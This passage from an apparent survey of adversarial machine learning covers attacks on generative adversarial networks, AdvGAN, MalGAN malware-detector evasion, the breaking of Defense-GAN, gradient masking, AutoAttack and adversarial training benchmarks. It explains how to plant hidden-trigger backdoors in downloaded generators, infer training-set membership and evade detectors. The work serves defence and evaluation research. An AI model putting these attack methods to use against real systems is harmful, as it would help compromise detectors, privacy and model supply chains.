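Here x_t is the picture the attacker wants, and d is a distance between pictures. The term mᵢ(z) is the average of the i-th powers of the code's entries, and μᵢ is its expected value for a random code. For a standard normal distribution, the first four μᵢ are 0, 1, 0 and 3. The weights ωᵢ set how closely mᵢ(z) must match μᵢ.

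For ordinary generators without class labels, at least 99% of the codes passed the statistical tests in every setting. Longer codes gave better copies of the target. For a CIFAR-10 generator with normally distributed codes, the mean squared error fell from 0.0106 with 100 entries to 0.0037 with 512. Without the penalty that disguises the code, the errors would have been 0.0089 and 0.0027, so the disguise made the copies only a little worse. A generator of coloured digits did worse, with an error of 0.044 even at 512 entries, perhaps because it had learned a narrower range of shapes and textures. Since nearly all the codes pass, checking them is a poor safeguard. Checking the finished picture is more promising because the attack doesn't disguise it.

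### Photographs that spoil a deepfake

Some GANs take a photograph as input and change the person's expression, hair colour or age. Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, attacked these networks on behalf of the people in the photographs. The perturbation should be invisible in the photograph but ruin any edited version of it:

maximise ‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

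G(x) is the edit that the network would have made to the original photograph. The distance has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, so the gradient gives no direction there and the search has to start slightly away from the original photograph.

Ruiz and colleagues counted an output as disrupted if its L2 error was at least 0.05, a level at which the damage was very noticeable. The table gives the percentage of outputs disrupted. The two iterative attacks took 20 steps, and the budget was 0.05 unless stated otherwise.

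| Network and task | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, hair colour, gender and age | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GANimation, facial expressions | 0 | 34.9 | 30.4 |
| GANimation, budget of 0.1 | 1.5 | 93.9 | 83.7 |
| pix2pixHD, street scenes from label maps | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| CycleGAN, zebras to horses | 21 | 100 | 100 |
| CycleGAN, photographs to Monet paintings | 22 | 100 | 100 |

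GANimation's resistance may come from copying much of the input photograph directly into the output, which leaves the attacker less to distort.

The person in the photograph does not know which edit someone will attempt, and a perturbation that spoils a smile may not spoil a change of hair colour. Ruiz and colleagues therefore used a different edit at each step of the attack, or added up the losses for all the edits. Blurring the photograph before editing it was an effective defence if the attacker did not know the type and strength of the blur. Ruiz and colleagues overcame this defence by cycling through several blurs during the attack, a method similar to expectation over transformation but requiring less computation. When the attacker knew the defence, training both the generator and the discriminator on perturbed images reduced the damage more than blurring did, but strong attacks still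 succeeded.

The attacker had the editing network's weights in all these experiments. As with PhotoGuard, someone can later edit the picture with a different network, so the 100% figures are a best case.

### Generators with a hidden trigger

Training a good generator is expensive, and many developers download one instead. The supplier can plant a backdoor in it. The simplest construction in *The Devil is in the GAN* (2021) is a switch between two generators:

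G\*(z) = G(z) if z is an ordinary code, and G_target(z) if z contains the trigger

G is a harmless generator and G_target produces whatever the attacker wants. The attacker needs a finished generator to build on, but not the original training data. In *BAAAN* (2020), the trigger is a single changed value in the input code. The attacker trains the network to produce the original kind of data from ordinary codes and data from a different, chosen distribution when the code contains the trigger.

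Inspecting samples is almost useless against this attack. If the trigger is a value above 10 in the input's first entry, a standard normal draw will set it off about once in 10²³ attempts, so a buyer who generates a million pictures will see only normal ones. *The Devil is in the GAN* reports a 0% detection rate for the two-generator version when the defender looks only at outputs, and concludes that the defender needs to see inside the model. A second generator attached to the first would be easy to spot that way, but more careful attackers can train a single network from scratch with a modified objective, or retrain a harmless generator, with or without changing its layers.

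The trigger has an effect only if someone gives the generator a code that contains it. This is easy if the service accepts codes from users, and much harder if it samples every code itself.

### Finding out who was in the training data

A hospital might publish a generator of retinal scans instead of the scans themselves. Someone who has a patient's scan could then try to find out whether the hospital used it to train the generator. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) presented the first such attacks, called membership inference attacks, on generative models. They exploit overfitting in the discriminator, which is trained on the same records many times and tends to score them as more real than similar records it was not trained on. An attacker who has the discriminator ranks candidate records by its score, D(x), and guesses that the highest-scoring ones were in the training set. An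 attacker who doesn't have it can train a new GAN on the target's outputs and use that GAN's discriminator instead.

Hayes and colleagues tested the attacks on several models of faces, CIFAR-10 photographs and images of diabetic eye disease. The defences they tried either failed, made training much less stable or made the samples much worse.

Discriminators are rarely published, so later attacks work with the generator. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, classified attacks by how much of the model the attacker can reach. Their basic test measures how closely the generator can reproduce a record x, compared with a reference generator G_ref trained on other data:

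min_z d(x, G(z)) − min_z d(x, G_ref(z))

A strongly negative value suggests that x was in the training set. The subtraction corrects for plain pictures, which any generator can reproduce well whether or not it was trained on them. Generators trained on few images are most at risk because they can memorise those images.

*Reconstruction and Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019) tests an attack on GANs that needs only generated samples. The attack counts how many samples fall close to a record to infer whether that record was in the training data. GANs leaked less than variational autoencoders in these tests. The paper also points out that a regulator may want to know whether a developer used a whole dataset, which is easier to determine. If a test is right for 55% of individual records and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 1,000 records is right about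 99.9% of the time. A generator can therefore reveal fairly little about whether any one patient's record was used in training and still reveal which hospital's archive the records came from.

### AdvGAN, a network that writes perturbations

The attacks in earlier sections solve a new optimisation problem for every input. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator to do the work once for all inputs. Their method, AdvGAN, has three networks, of which the target f stays fixed:

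1. The generator receives an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x).
2. The discriminator receives x + G(x) as well as unaltered images, and learns to tell them apart.
3. The target receives x + G(x), and its loss for the attacker's chosen class t shows how far the attack is from succeeding.
4. A penalty applies if the perturbation is longer than a limit c.
5. Training updates the generator and the discriminator in turn, over many images.

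The combined loss is

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

L_adv = E[ℓ_f(x + G(x), t)]

L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))]

L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]

The generator minimises L, the discriminator maximises it, and α and β weight its terms. For ℓ_f, Xiao and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's logit margin. On MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the full loss and 91.1% without the discriminator, so the discriminator term, meant to keep the images realistic, also helped to fool the target.

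After training, AdvGAN produces each adversarial example with one pass through the generator and none through the target. Xiao and colleagues measured less than 0.01 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and over three hours for an optimisation attack. They gave no time for PGD, but each of its steps takes about as long as one FGSM step, so 40 steps would take about 2.4 seconds for 1,000 examples. These times exclude training the generator, which must be repeated for each new target network or class because the loss depends on both. AdvGAN therefore suits an attacker with a great many inputs and one target. For a test on a few thousand images, PGD is probably faster overall.

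To attack a black-box target, Xiao and colleagues trained a copy of it and attacked the copy. When they trained the copy only once, on ordinary images, the attack's success rates were 10.3% and 13.3% against two CIFAR-10 networks. They then alternated between improving the generator and querying the target with the newest adversarial examples to correct the copy, which raised the rates to 78.5% and 81.8%. Papernot and colleagues had also improved their copies through queries near the decision boundary.

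In 2017 Madry's group invited researchers to attack an adversarially trained digit classifier whose weights it kept secret, with an L∞ budget of 0.3. AdvGAN came first, and the abstract of Xiao and colleagues' paper gives this result, its best known, as "92.76% accuracy". The figure is easy to misread. On the leaderboard of the *mnist challenge* (2017), it is the accuracy of the classifier under attack, so lower is better for the attacker. The classifier got only 7.24% of the AdvGAN images wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the attack. The runner-up, PGD on three similar networks, left its accuracy at 93.54%.

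In a white-box test on a public version of the network, AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for PGD. The gap is weak evidence about the two methods in general, because the challenge organisers' own PGD runs on the formerly secret version left accuracy at 92.52% with one start but 89.62% with 50 random restarts. By 2021 the best white-box entry had reduced accuracy to 88.00%. The classifier was robust to both kinds of attack within this perturbation budget.

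Xiao and colleagues also asked people whether AdvGAN's images or the originals looked more realistic. People chose the altered image 49.4% of the time, about what they would by guessing. But the L∞ budget for these photographs was only 0.01, and most perturbations that small would be hard to see, so the result doesn't show that the discriminator made the images look more natural.

### Moving through the latent space

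The generator can also supply the whole image instead of a perturbation. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, looked for changes that a person might plausibly have made, such as a thicker pen stroke. They trained a generator G and a separate inverter I, which maps an image to a code, and searched for

x\* = G(z\*), where z\* minimises ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

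The search samples codes at random in a growing region around I(x) until one of the resulting images changes the classifier's prediction. A faster version starts with a wide region and narrows it. Neither version uses gradients from the classifier, so the method also works on random forests, which have none.

In a small study of 20 digits, people judged 88% of the adversarial examples made for a random forest to look handwritten, but only 71% of those made for LeNet, a convolutional network. LeNet was more accurate, and fooling it required larger moves in the latent space (1.61 on average, compared with 1.24). Across 80 classifiers, accuracy and the size of the required move rose together, so Zhao and colleagues proposed using move size to estimate accuracy when no labels are available.

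The method relies on small moves preserving the class, but a large move may change what the image shows. The problem was clearer in text, where the method altered one sentence of a pair and a classifier had to determine whether the other sentence implied or contradicted it. People found 81% of the sentences that fooled an LSTM similar to the originals, but only 58% of those that fooled a more accurate model, so the examples are more convincing against weaker classifiers.

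The approach also found an ordinary fault in Google Translate as it stood in October 2017. A search for English sentences with two verbs whose German translation had only one turned up "People sitting in a living room eating", whose translation omitted "eating".

### Images with no original

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) dropped the usual requirement that an adversarial example be a slightly altered copy of an existing image. They call any image an unrestricted adversarial example if the classifier's answer differs from a person's. An attacker who manufactures a new stop sign, for example, has no reason to copy an existing one pixel by pixel.

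Their generator takes a class y as well as a code. To produce an image that people see as y and the classifier f labels as t, the attack starts from a random code z⁰ and minimises

−log f(t | G(z, y)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(y | G(z, y))

The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer. The second keeps the code's m entries near their starting values, which stops the search from finding the same image every time. Here ε limits movement in the code. The third term uses c, a second classifier trained with the GAN, which should still classify the image as y.

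*AT-GAN* (2019) points out that c can be fooled too, so only people can confirm that the image shows what it should. Song and colleagues had five people label each image and took the majority vote. Against two digit classifiers with certified defences, 86.6% and 88.8% of the generated images that fooled the classifier also passed this check. The certificates guarantee that perturbations with an L∞ size of 0.1 can fool the classifiers on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of digits, respectively. The attack uses a different threat model, so it does not refute the certificates, but it shows how little they cover.

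Adversarial training did no better. The table gives success rates in per cent. The two columns are only roughly comparable, because a PGD attack succeeded if it produced any wrong answer, whereas a generated image had to produce a chosen one.

| Adversarially trained classifier | PGD within the budget | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.4 | 85.2 |
| SVHN house numbers | 59.9 | 84.2 |
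| CelebA faces, by gender | 20.5 | 91.1 |

People could usually tell the generated images from real digits when they saw the two side by side, picking out the artificial one 76.8% and 78.2% of the time for the two certified classifiers. PGD examples with budgets large enough for similar success rates were easier to spot, at 92.9% and 87.6%. Results also varied by digit, and only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images meant to be a 1 passed the human check.

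Most images worked only on the network they were made for. An ordinarily trained network of the same design correctly classified 95.1% of the verified images that fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network. So even without the budget, the attack depended on weaknesses of one set of weights, and the attacker needed access to them.

### Malware and network traffic

Altered software and traffic must still work, though they have no visual quality to preserve. Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, represented each program by 160 yes-or-no features, one for each system function it might call. Their MalGAN has a generator that selects features to add but never removes any, and a substitute detector that is trained to imitate the real one from its outputs.

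Detection rates on test programs fell from 92–96% to at most 0.19% when the attacker and the detector learned from the same data. With separate training data, the detection rate was at most 2.11%. The target detectors included decision trees and random forests as well as neural networks.

However, MalGAN outputs a row of 160 bits, and the detection rates are for altered rows. Hu and Tan did not build the corresponding programs and check that they ran and still did harm. A detector that watches a program's behaviour would not be affected by functions that the program lists but never uses. The attacker must also know which features the detector reads and be able to query it many times during training.

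The same objection applies more strongly to generated network traffic because its features depend on one another. A generator might produce a connection with ten packets, 5,000 bytes in total and an average packet size of 900 bytes, which is arithmetically impossible. Even a consistent row may describe traffic that no longer follows the protocol or carries out the intrusion. Like ordinary PGD on tables, a GAN can produce impossible rows, because its discriminator rewards plausible rows but does not enforce the rules. Near-perfect evasion rates in this literature should count as results about feature vectors until someone turns the vectors back into files or packets.

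### Defense-GAN

If a generator produces only normal images, it might also clean up abnormal ones. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, put one in front of a classifier:

1. Train a generator on unaltered images.
2. For each input x, pick ten random codes and run 200 steps of gradient descent from each to minimise ‖G(z) − x‖².
3. Give the classifier the best reconstruction, G(z\*), instead of x.

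The generator is meant to reproduce the digit but not the perturbation. With too many descent steps, the reconstruction starts to copy the perturbation too. The distance between the input x and its reconstruction G(z\*) can also be used to detect attacks.

The defence appeared to work very well. The table shows one classifier's percentage accuracy under FGSM with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The black-box attacker computed its adversarial examples on a surrogate model.

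| Dataset and attacker | No defence | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white-box | 21.7 | 98.8 |
| MNIST, black-box | 63.4 | 93.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, white-box | 10.2 | 87.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, black-box | 51.3 | 58.6 |

In the last column, with the defence in place, the white-box attacker did worse than the one who knew almost nothing. A well-designed white-box attack should never do worse, since the attacker can always fall back on the surrogate. The difficulty of sending gradients back through 200 descent steps, which Samangouei and colleagues took as a strength of the method, was gradient masking.

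A 2018 attack avoided those steps by running the reconstruction normally in the forward pass and replacing it with a simple approximation in the backward pass. This reduced accuracy on MNIST from a claimed 96% to 55%. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, finished the job in a 2019 revision of their paper. They searched for adversarial images among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect reconstruction would leave unchanged:

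maximise E_τ[ ℓ(G(z) + τ) ] subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ ≤ 4.0

ℓ is Carlini and Wagner's margin in favour of a wrong class. Defense-GAN's reconstruction is imperfect and shifts the image slightly, so the attack averages over small random shifts τ. Accuracy fell to 3%, or 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended. An L2 budget of 4.0 is large, more than 40% of the length of a typical digit, but the L∞ budget in the original tests allowed up to 8.4.

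A better optimiser would not fix the defence, which assumes that adversarial examples lie away from the images a generator can produce. Both this attack and Song and colleagues' images contradict that assumption. *Generative Models for Security* (2021), a survey, makes the same point about generated examples, which contain no separate perturbation for the generator to remove. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists Defense-GAN as broken.

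Jalal and colleagues made better use of the generator by searching for pairs of input codes whose images are close together but which the classifier labels differently. They then trained the classifier on these pairs alongside ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD attacks with an L2 budget of 1.5 rose to 96.26%, from 91.88% for the best earlier method. The approach depends on a generator that covers the data well, which is much easier to achieve for digits than for photographs.

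### What diffusion models have taken over

Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, and by 2026 they have displaced GANs in most image generation and editing. Research on attacking generators has largely shifted to diffusion models as well. Protective perturbations for photographs now mostly target the encoders of latent diffusion models, and researchers have planted backdoors in the denoising process. The privacy problem has also grown, as Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that diffusion models leaked more of their training images than GANs did.

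Diffusion models have replaced GANs in defence too. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) adds noise to an input, then uses a diffusion model to remove it, with the aim of removing the adversarial perturbation as well. As with Defense-GAN, stronger adaptive attacks later showed much lower robustness than the first tests had, though it did not fall to a few per cent. Attackers also use diffusion models, steering the denoising steps towards realistic images that a classifier gets wrong.

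GANs have remained in use more as attack tools than as targets. A generator like AdvGAN's needs a single pass per example, whereas a diffusion model usually needs many. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) rebuilt AdvGAN's generator as a dynamical system to make its examples transfer better and look closer to the originals. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) still searches a GAN's latent space, evolving a population of codes towards images the classifier gets wrong. GANs suit this kind of search because a short code fully determines each image.

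## Measuring attacks and comparing architectures

Between 2018 and 2019, Defense-GAN's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 96% to 3% as attacks on the same defence improved. Robust accuracy measures the share of inputs that survive the attacks tried, so it is an upper bound on the share that would survive every attack within the budget. Combining attacks also lowers the bound. Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly and two attacks each fool 40 of them, with 25 images in common. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they fool 55 images, which lowers it to 45%.

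Low robust accuracy is therefore much stronger evidence of vulnerability than high robust accuracy is of security. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack refutes a defence, while the defence's designers have to show that no such attack exists.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients when adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer help an attacker find them. This can happen by accident, when softmax becomes so flat that rounding turns the gradient of the cross-entropy loss into exactly zero. For example, if a network's logits for an image are 3, 1 and 0, multiplying them all by 100 leaves the prediction unchanged but gives PGD no gradient to follow.

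Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Almost every entry of its input gradient was zero, and it kept 79.67% accuracy under an attack that used the cross-entropy loss, compared with 81.30% on unaltered images. Dividing its logits by a constant brought the gradient back. Carlini and Wagner's logit margin also avoids the zero, but it grows with the logits, from 2 to 200 in the example above. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by another difference between logits:

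DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the true class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The example gives −2/3 with or without the factor of 100. The attack cut the network's accuracy to 41.16% when it used a targeted version of this loss.

A layer that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth also blocks gradients, since its output is flat between jumps. Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real layer in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth function, often the identity, in the backward pass. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.52, which the layer rounds to 0.5. If the loss at 0.5 rises by 3 per unit of pixel value, the attacker uses 3 as the gradient and raises the pixel to 0.56. The layer now rounds it to 0.6, and the loss goes up by about 0.3. The real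 layer has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced it in both directions, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

Some defences add random changes to the input or the network, so the gradient varies each time it is computed. The attacker can average several gradients, a method called expectation over transformation. Croce and Hein used 20 gradients per step, which helped lower one randomised defence's accuracy under attack from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. Other defences run a long optimisation before classifying. Against these, the attacker can search among the inputs that the optimisation would leave unchanged, as Jalal and colleagues did with Defense-GAN.

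Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each sign means that the gradient attack has missed adversarial examples it should have found. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence that the attack worked properly. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some defences mask gradients without showing these signs.

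### Twenty broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the other two used forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues' new attacks completely defeated six of the seven, leaving accuracies of 0% to 9%, and partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN.

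Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. Almost no defence papers did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke all thirteen of the recent defences they selected, although almost all had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. In twelve cases the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked, and in the other they did not reply.

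Many of the original tests reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it. Others optimised a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded. If a defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, the loss might add the attack's progress against the classifier to its progress against the detector. That total can be high even when the attack fools only the classifier and the detector still rejects the input, and a better optimiser would not fix this.

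Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences without new techniques, using simpler attacks than those in the original papers. But no single attack would have broken all thirteen, and they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The graph defences that failed in 2023 had mostly been tested against attacks computed on undefended networks, so the practice of testing with adaptive attacks had not spread to every field.

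### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein published a fixed test a month later. AutoAttack requires no tuning, and they proposed it as the minimum that any new defence should pass. It combines four attacks:

- APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, aimed at the same nine classes.
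- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving the step, it continues from the best point so far. An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks fools the network.

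Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models without random components, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four CIFAR-10 defences, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
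|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry's adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| The network with near-zero gradients | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang's replacement for cross-entropy training | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

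In k-winners-take-all, each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input switch different units on and the gradient is a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. FAB failed on every image against this network, while Square Attack did best. The second row is a milder case, in which masking made one attack perform badly but the designers' own tests were good enough to come within three points of AutoAttack's result.

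*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still described AutoAttack as the standard tool. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses it for every entry. Because designers can adapt a defence to a fixed test, RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks.

### Testing the attacks

An evaluation also depends on the attack's code. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and, after dropping some weak ones, on four ImageNet networks. Each attack had 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their score, optimality, uses the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget:

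optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

A is the area under the curve for the attack being tested. A* is the area for an imaginary attack that matches the best of the 102 attacks on each image, ρ is the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the budget at which the imaginary attack fools the network on every image. With ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 10, A = 4.5 and A* = 3, the optimality is (0.9 × 10 − 4.5)/(0.9 × 10 − 3) = 4.5/6, or 75%.

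On CIFAR-10, the best attack for each of the four norms scored between 92.9% and 98.4%. The best L∞ attack was the targeted version of APGD, while FGSM scored 62.9%. None of the top attacks used a fixed step size. No attack reached 100%, which supports combining several attacks.

Different versions of APGD gave very different results. Under an L1 budget on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9%, but the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library, scored about 26%. ART restarts the search five times by default instead of once, which used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet with the L∞ norm, the original code scored only 39.1%, while a version in another library that uses the DLR loss by default scored 97%. A robustness claim should therefore name the library and its settings as well as the attack.

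### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Most of the defences that have survived such tests are forms of adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it in 2014 by training a maxout network on a mixture of ordinary MNIST digits and FGSM examples, which they recomputed as the weights changed. The error on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a network trained against one large step may still fail against several small ones, and in 2017 Madry and colleagues used PGD instead. They wrote the goal as

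min_θ E[ max_‖δ‖∞≤ε L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's fixed-budget problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training of the weights θ. The procedure alternates between them:

1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run a few steps of PGD on each example.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

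PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so training with it does not guarantee robustness. It also requires more computation, since each update with three PGD steps takes four forward and backward passes instead of one. Accuracy on unaltered images is also lower. Madry's CIFAR-10 network reached 87%, while an undefended wide residual network that Athalye and colleagues trained reached 95%.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen steadily under AutoAttack. Madry's network scored 44.0%, and Carmon and colleagues reached 59.5% in 2019 with extra training data. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% with WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network with 94 layers, each 16 times the standard width. It still ranked first on RobustBench in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

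ImageNet models are usually tested with a budget of 4/255, half the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 30 ImageNet models and 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench at these budgets. In 2024, Zeyu Wang and colleagues reported roughly 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet, which may be the highest published. Their model was ViT-g, a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, adversarially trained on a very large collection of web images.

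Even the best of these networks fails on more than a quarter of the images under perturbations that are hard to see. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) states that adversarial training scales poorly with model size and does not carry over to other threat models. It argues that no existing defence combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness.

### The same attacks on several architectures

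Studies that run the same attacks on several architectures might show which is easiest to attack. *Testing the limits* (Zarras, 2025) applied four attacks to five small or medium-sized networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives each network's accuracy on MNIST before the attacks and how many percentage points each attack removed.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
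|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 92 | 68 | 33 | 91 | 11 |
| LeNet | 91 | 11 | 1 | 93 | 6 |
| Simple convolutional | 96 | 84 | 86 | 72 | 86 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96 | 8 | 3 | 96 | 17 |
| VGG11 | 96 | 4 | 15 | 93 | 2 |

The simple convolutional network looks the weakest under three attacks and the strongest under DeepFool. Such differences are more likely due to failed attacks than to the architectures, although Zarras credits VGG11's depth, for instance, for its resistance to Carlini and Wagner's attack. That attack and DeepFool both look for the smallest change that fools the network, with no fixed budget, so a properly tuned version of either should fool any of these networks on almost every image. PGD also did less damage than FGSM to three of the networks, which should not happen if the budgets were equal. Athalye and colleagues list both kinds of result as warning signs. Zarras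 used ART and acknowledges that the attacks were not tuned to the individual networks. In AttackBench, ART's version of DeepFool had an optimality of only 32.3% under L2 on CIFAR-10, and failed on 15% of images however large a perturbation it was allowed. The baseline figures also need care, because LeNet is reported to lose 93 points from an accuracy of 91%, which is impossible.

Comparing networks by their drop in accuracy can also be misleading. On CIFAR-10, FGSM lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy by only 3 points, from 18% to 15%, and the simple convolutional network's by 43 points, from 61% to 18%. But even on unaltered images, MobileNetV2 was not far above the 10% expected from guessing. All five networks scored between 15% and 19% after the attack, so the large differences in the drop mostly reflect each network's accuracy before it.

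*CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) compared a wider range of models on network intrusion detection data with 80 features per record. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack had an L∞ budget of 0.05. JSMA and HopSkipJump, which tend to change fewer features, had an L1 budget of 1. Tree models have no useful gradient, so only query-based attacks apply to them.

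| Model | FGSM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | JSMA | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 99.5 | 99.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 76.6 |
| Convolutional network | 93.5 | 92.4 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 78.5 |
| Recurrent network | 95.5 | 93.5 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 69.1 |
| Transformer | 97.5 | 96.5 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 68.4 |
| Logistic regression | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 98.4 | 39.8 |
| Decision tree | – | – | – | – | 99.7 |
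| Random forest | – | – | – | – | 97.9 |
| XGBoost | – | – | – | – | 97.7 |

The most successful L∞ attack on each of the four neural networks has nearly the same success rate, between 97.3% and 99.5%. This may be partly because network records have no pixel grid or word order for convolution or recurrence to use.

Zhang and colleagues call logistic regression the most robust of the models with gradients, but this holds only for the L∞ budget. That budget lets a linear score with weights wᵢ shift by up to 0.05 · Σ|wᵢ|, while an L1 budget of 1 lets it shift by up to the largest |wᵢ|. The model's collapse under JSMA therefore suggests that a few of the 80 features account for most of the total weight. ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries, gives yet another ranking. It succeeded on 2% to 3% of records against the neural networks and on 99.7% against the decision tree.

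### Size, training and budgets

Comparisons between adversarially trained networks avoid some of these problems, because robust accuracies near 50% leave room for differences. But they mix the effects of architecture with those of size and training. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists robust accuracies of 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a much larger WideResNet-70-16, both CIFAR-10 networks from the same 2021 work by Gowal and colleagues. Training can outweigh the advantage of size. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists one WideResNet-28-10 as ninth on RobustBench and a WideResNet-70-16 from another group as 43rd.

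Training also explains much of the apparent advantage of transformers. In 2021 Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size and found that the convolutional network could be just as robust when trained with the transformer's methods. The ImageNet leaderboard is consistent with this. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used the 24 highest-ranked models as of February 2025, which included both ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, and Swin-L, a transformer. A fair test would give each architecture the same data, a similar number of parameters, equal effort in tuning its training, and attacks adapted to it. It would also report accuracy across the full range of budgets, since the curves for two models can cross. Even with a common set of attacks, TabAttackBench found no consistent ranking among its models on tabular data.

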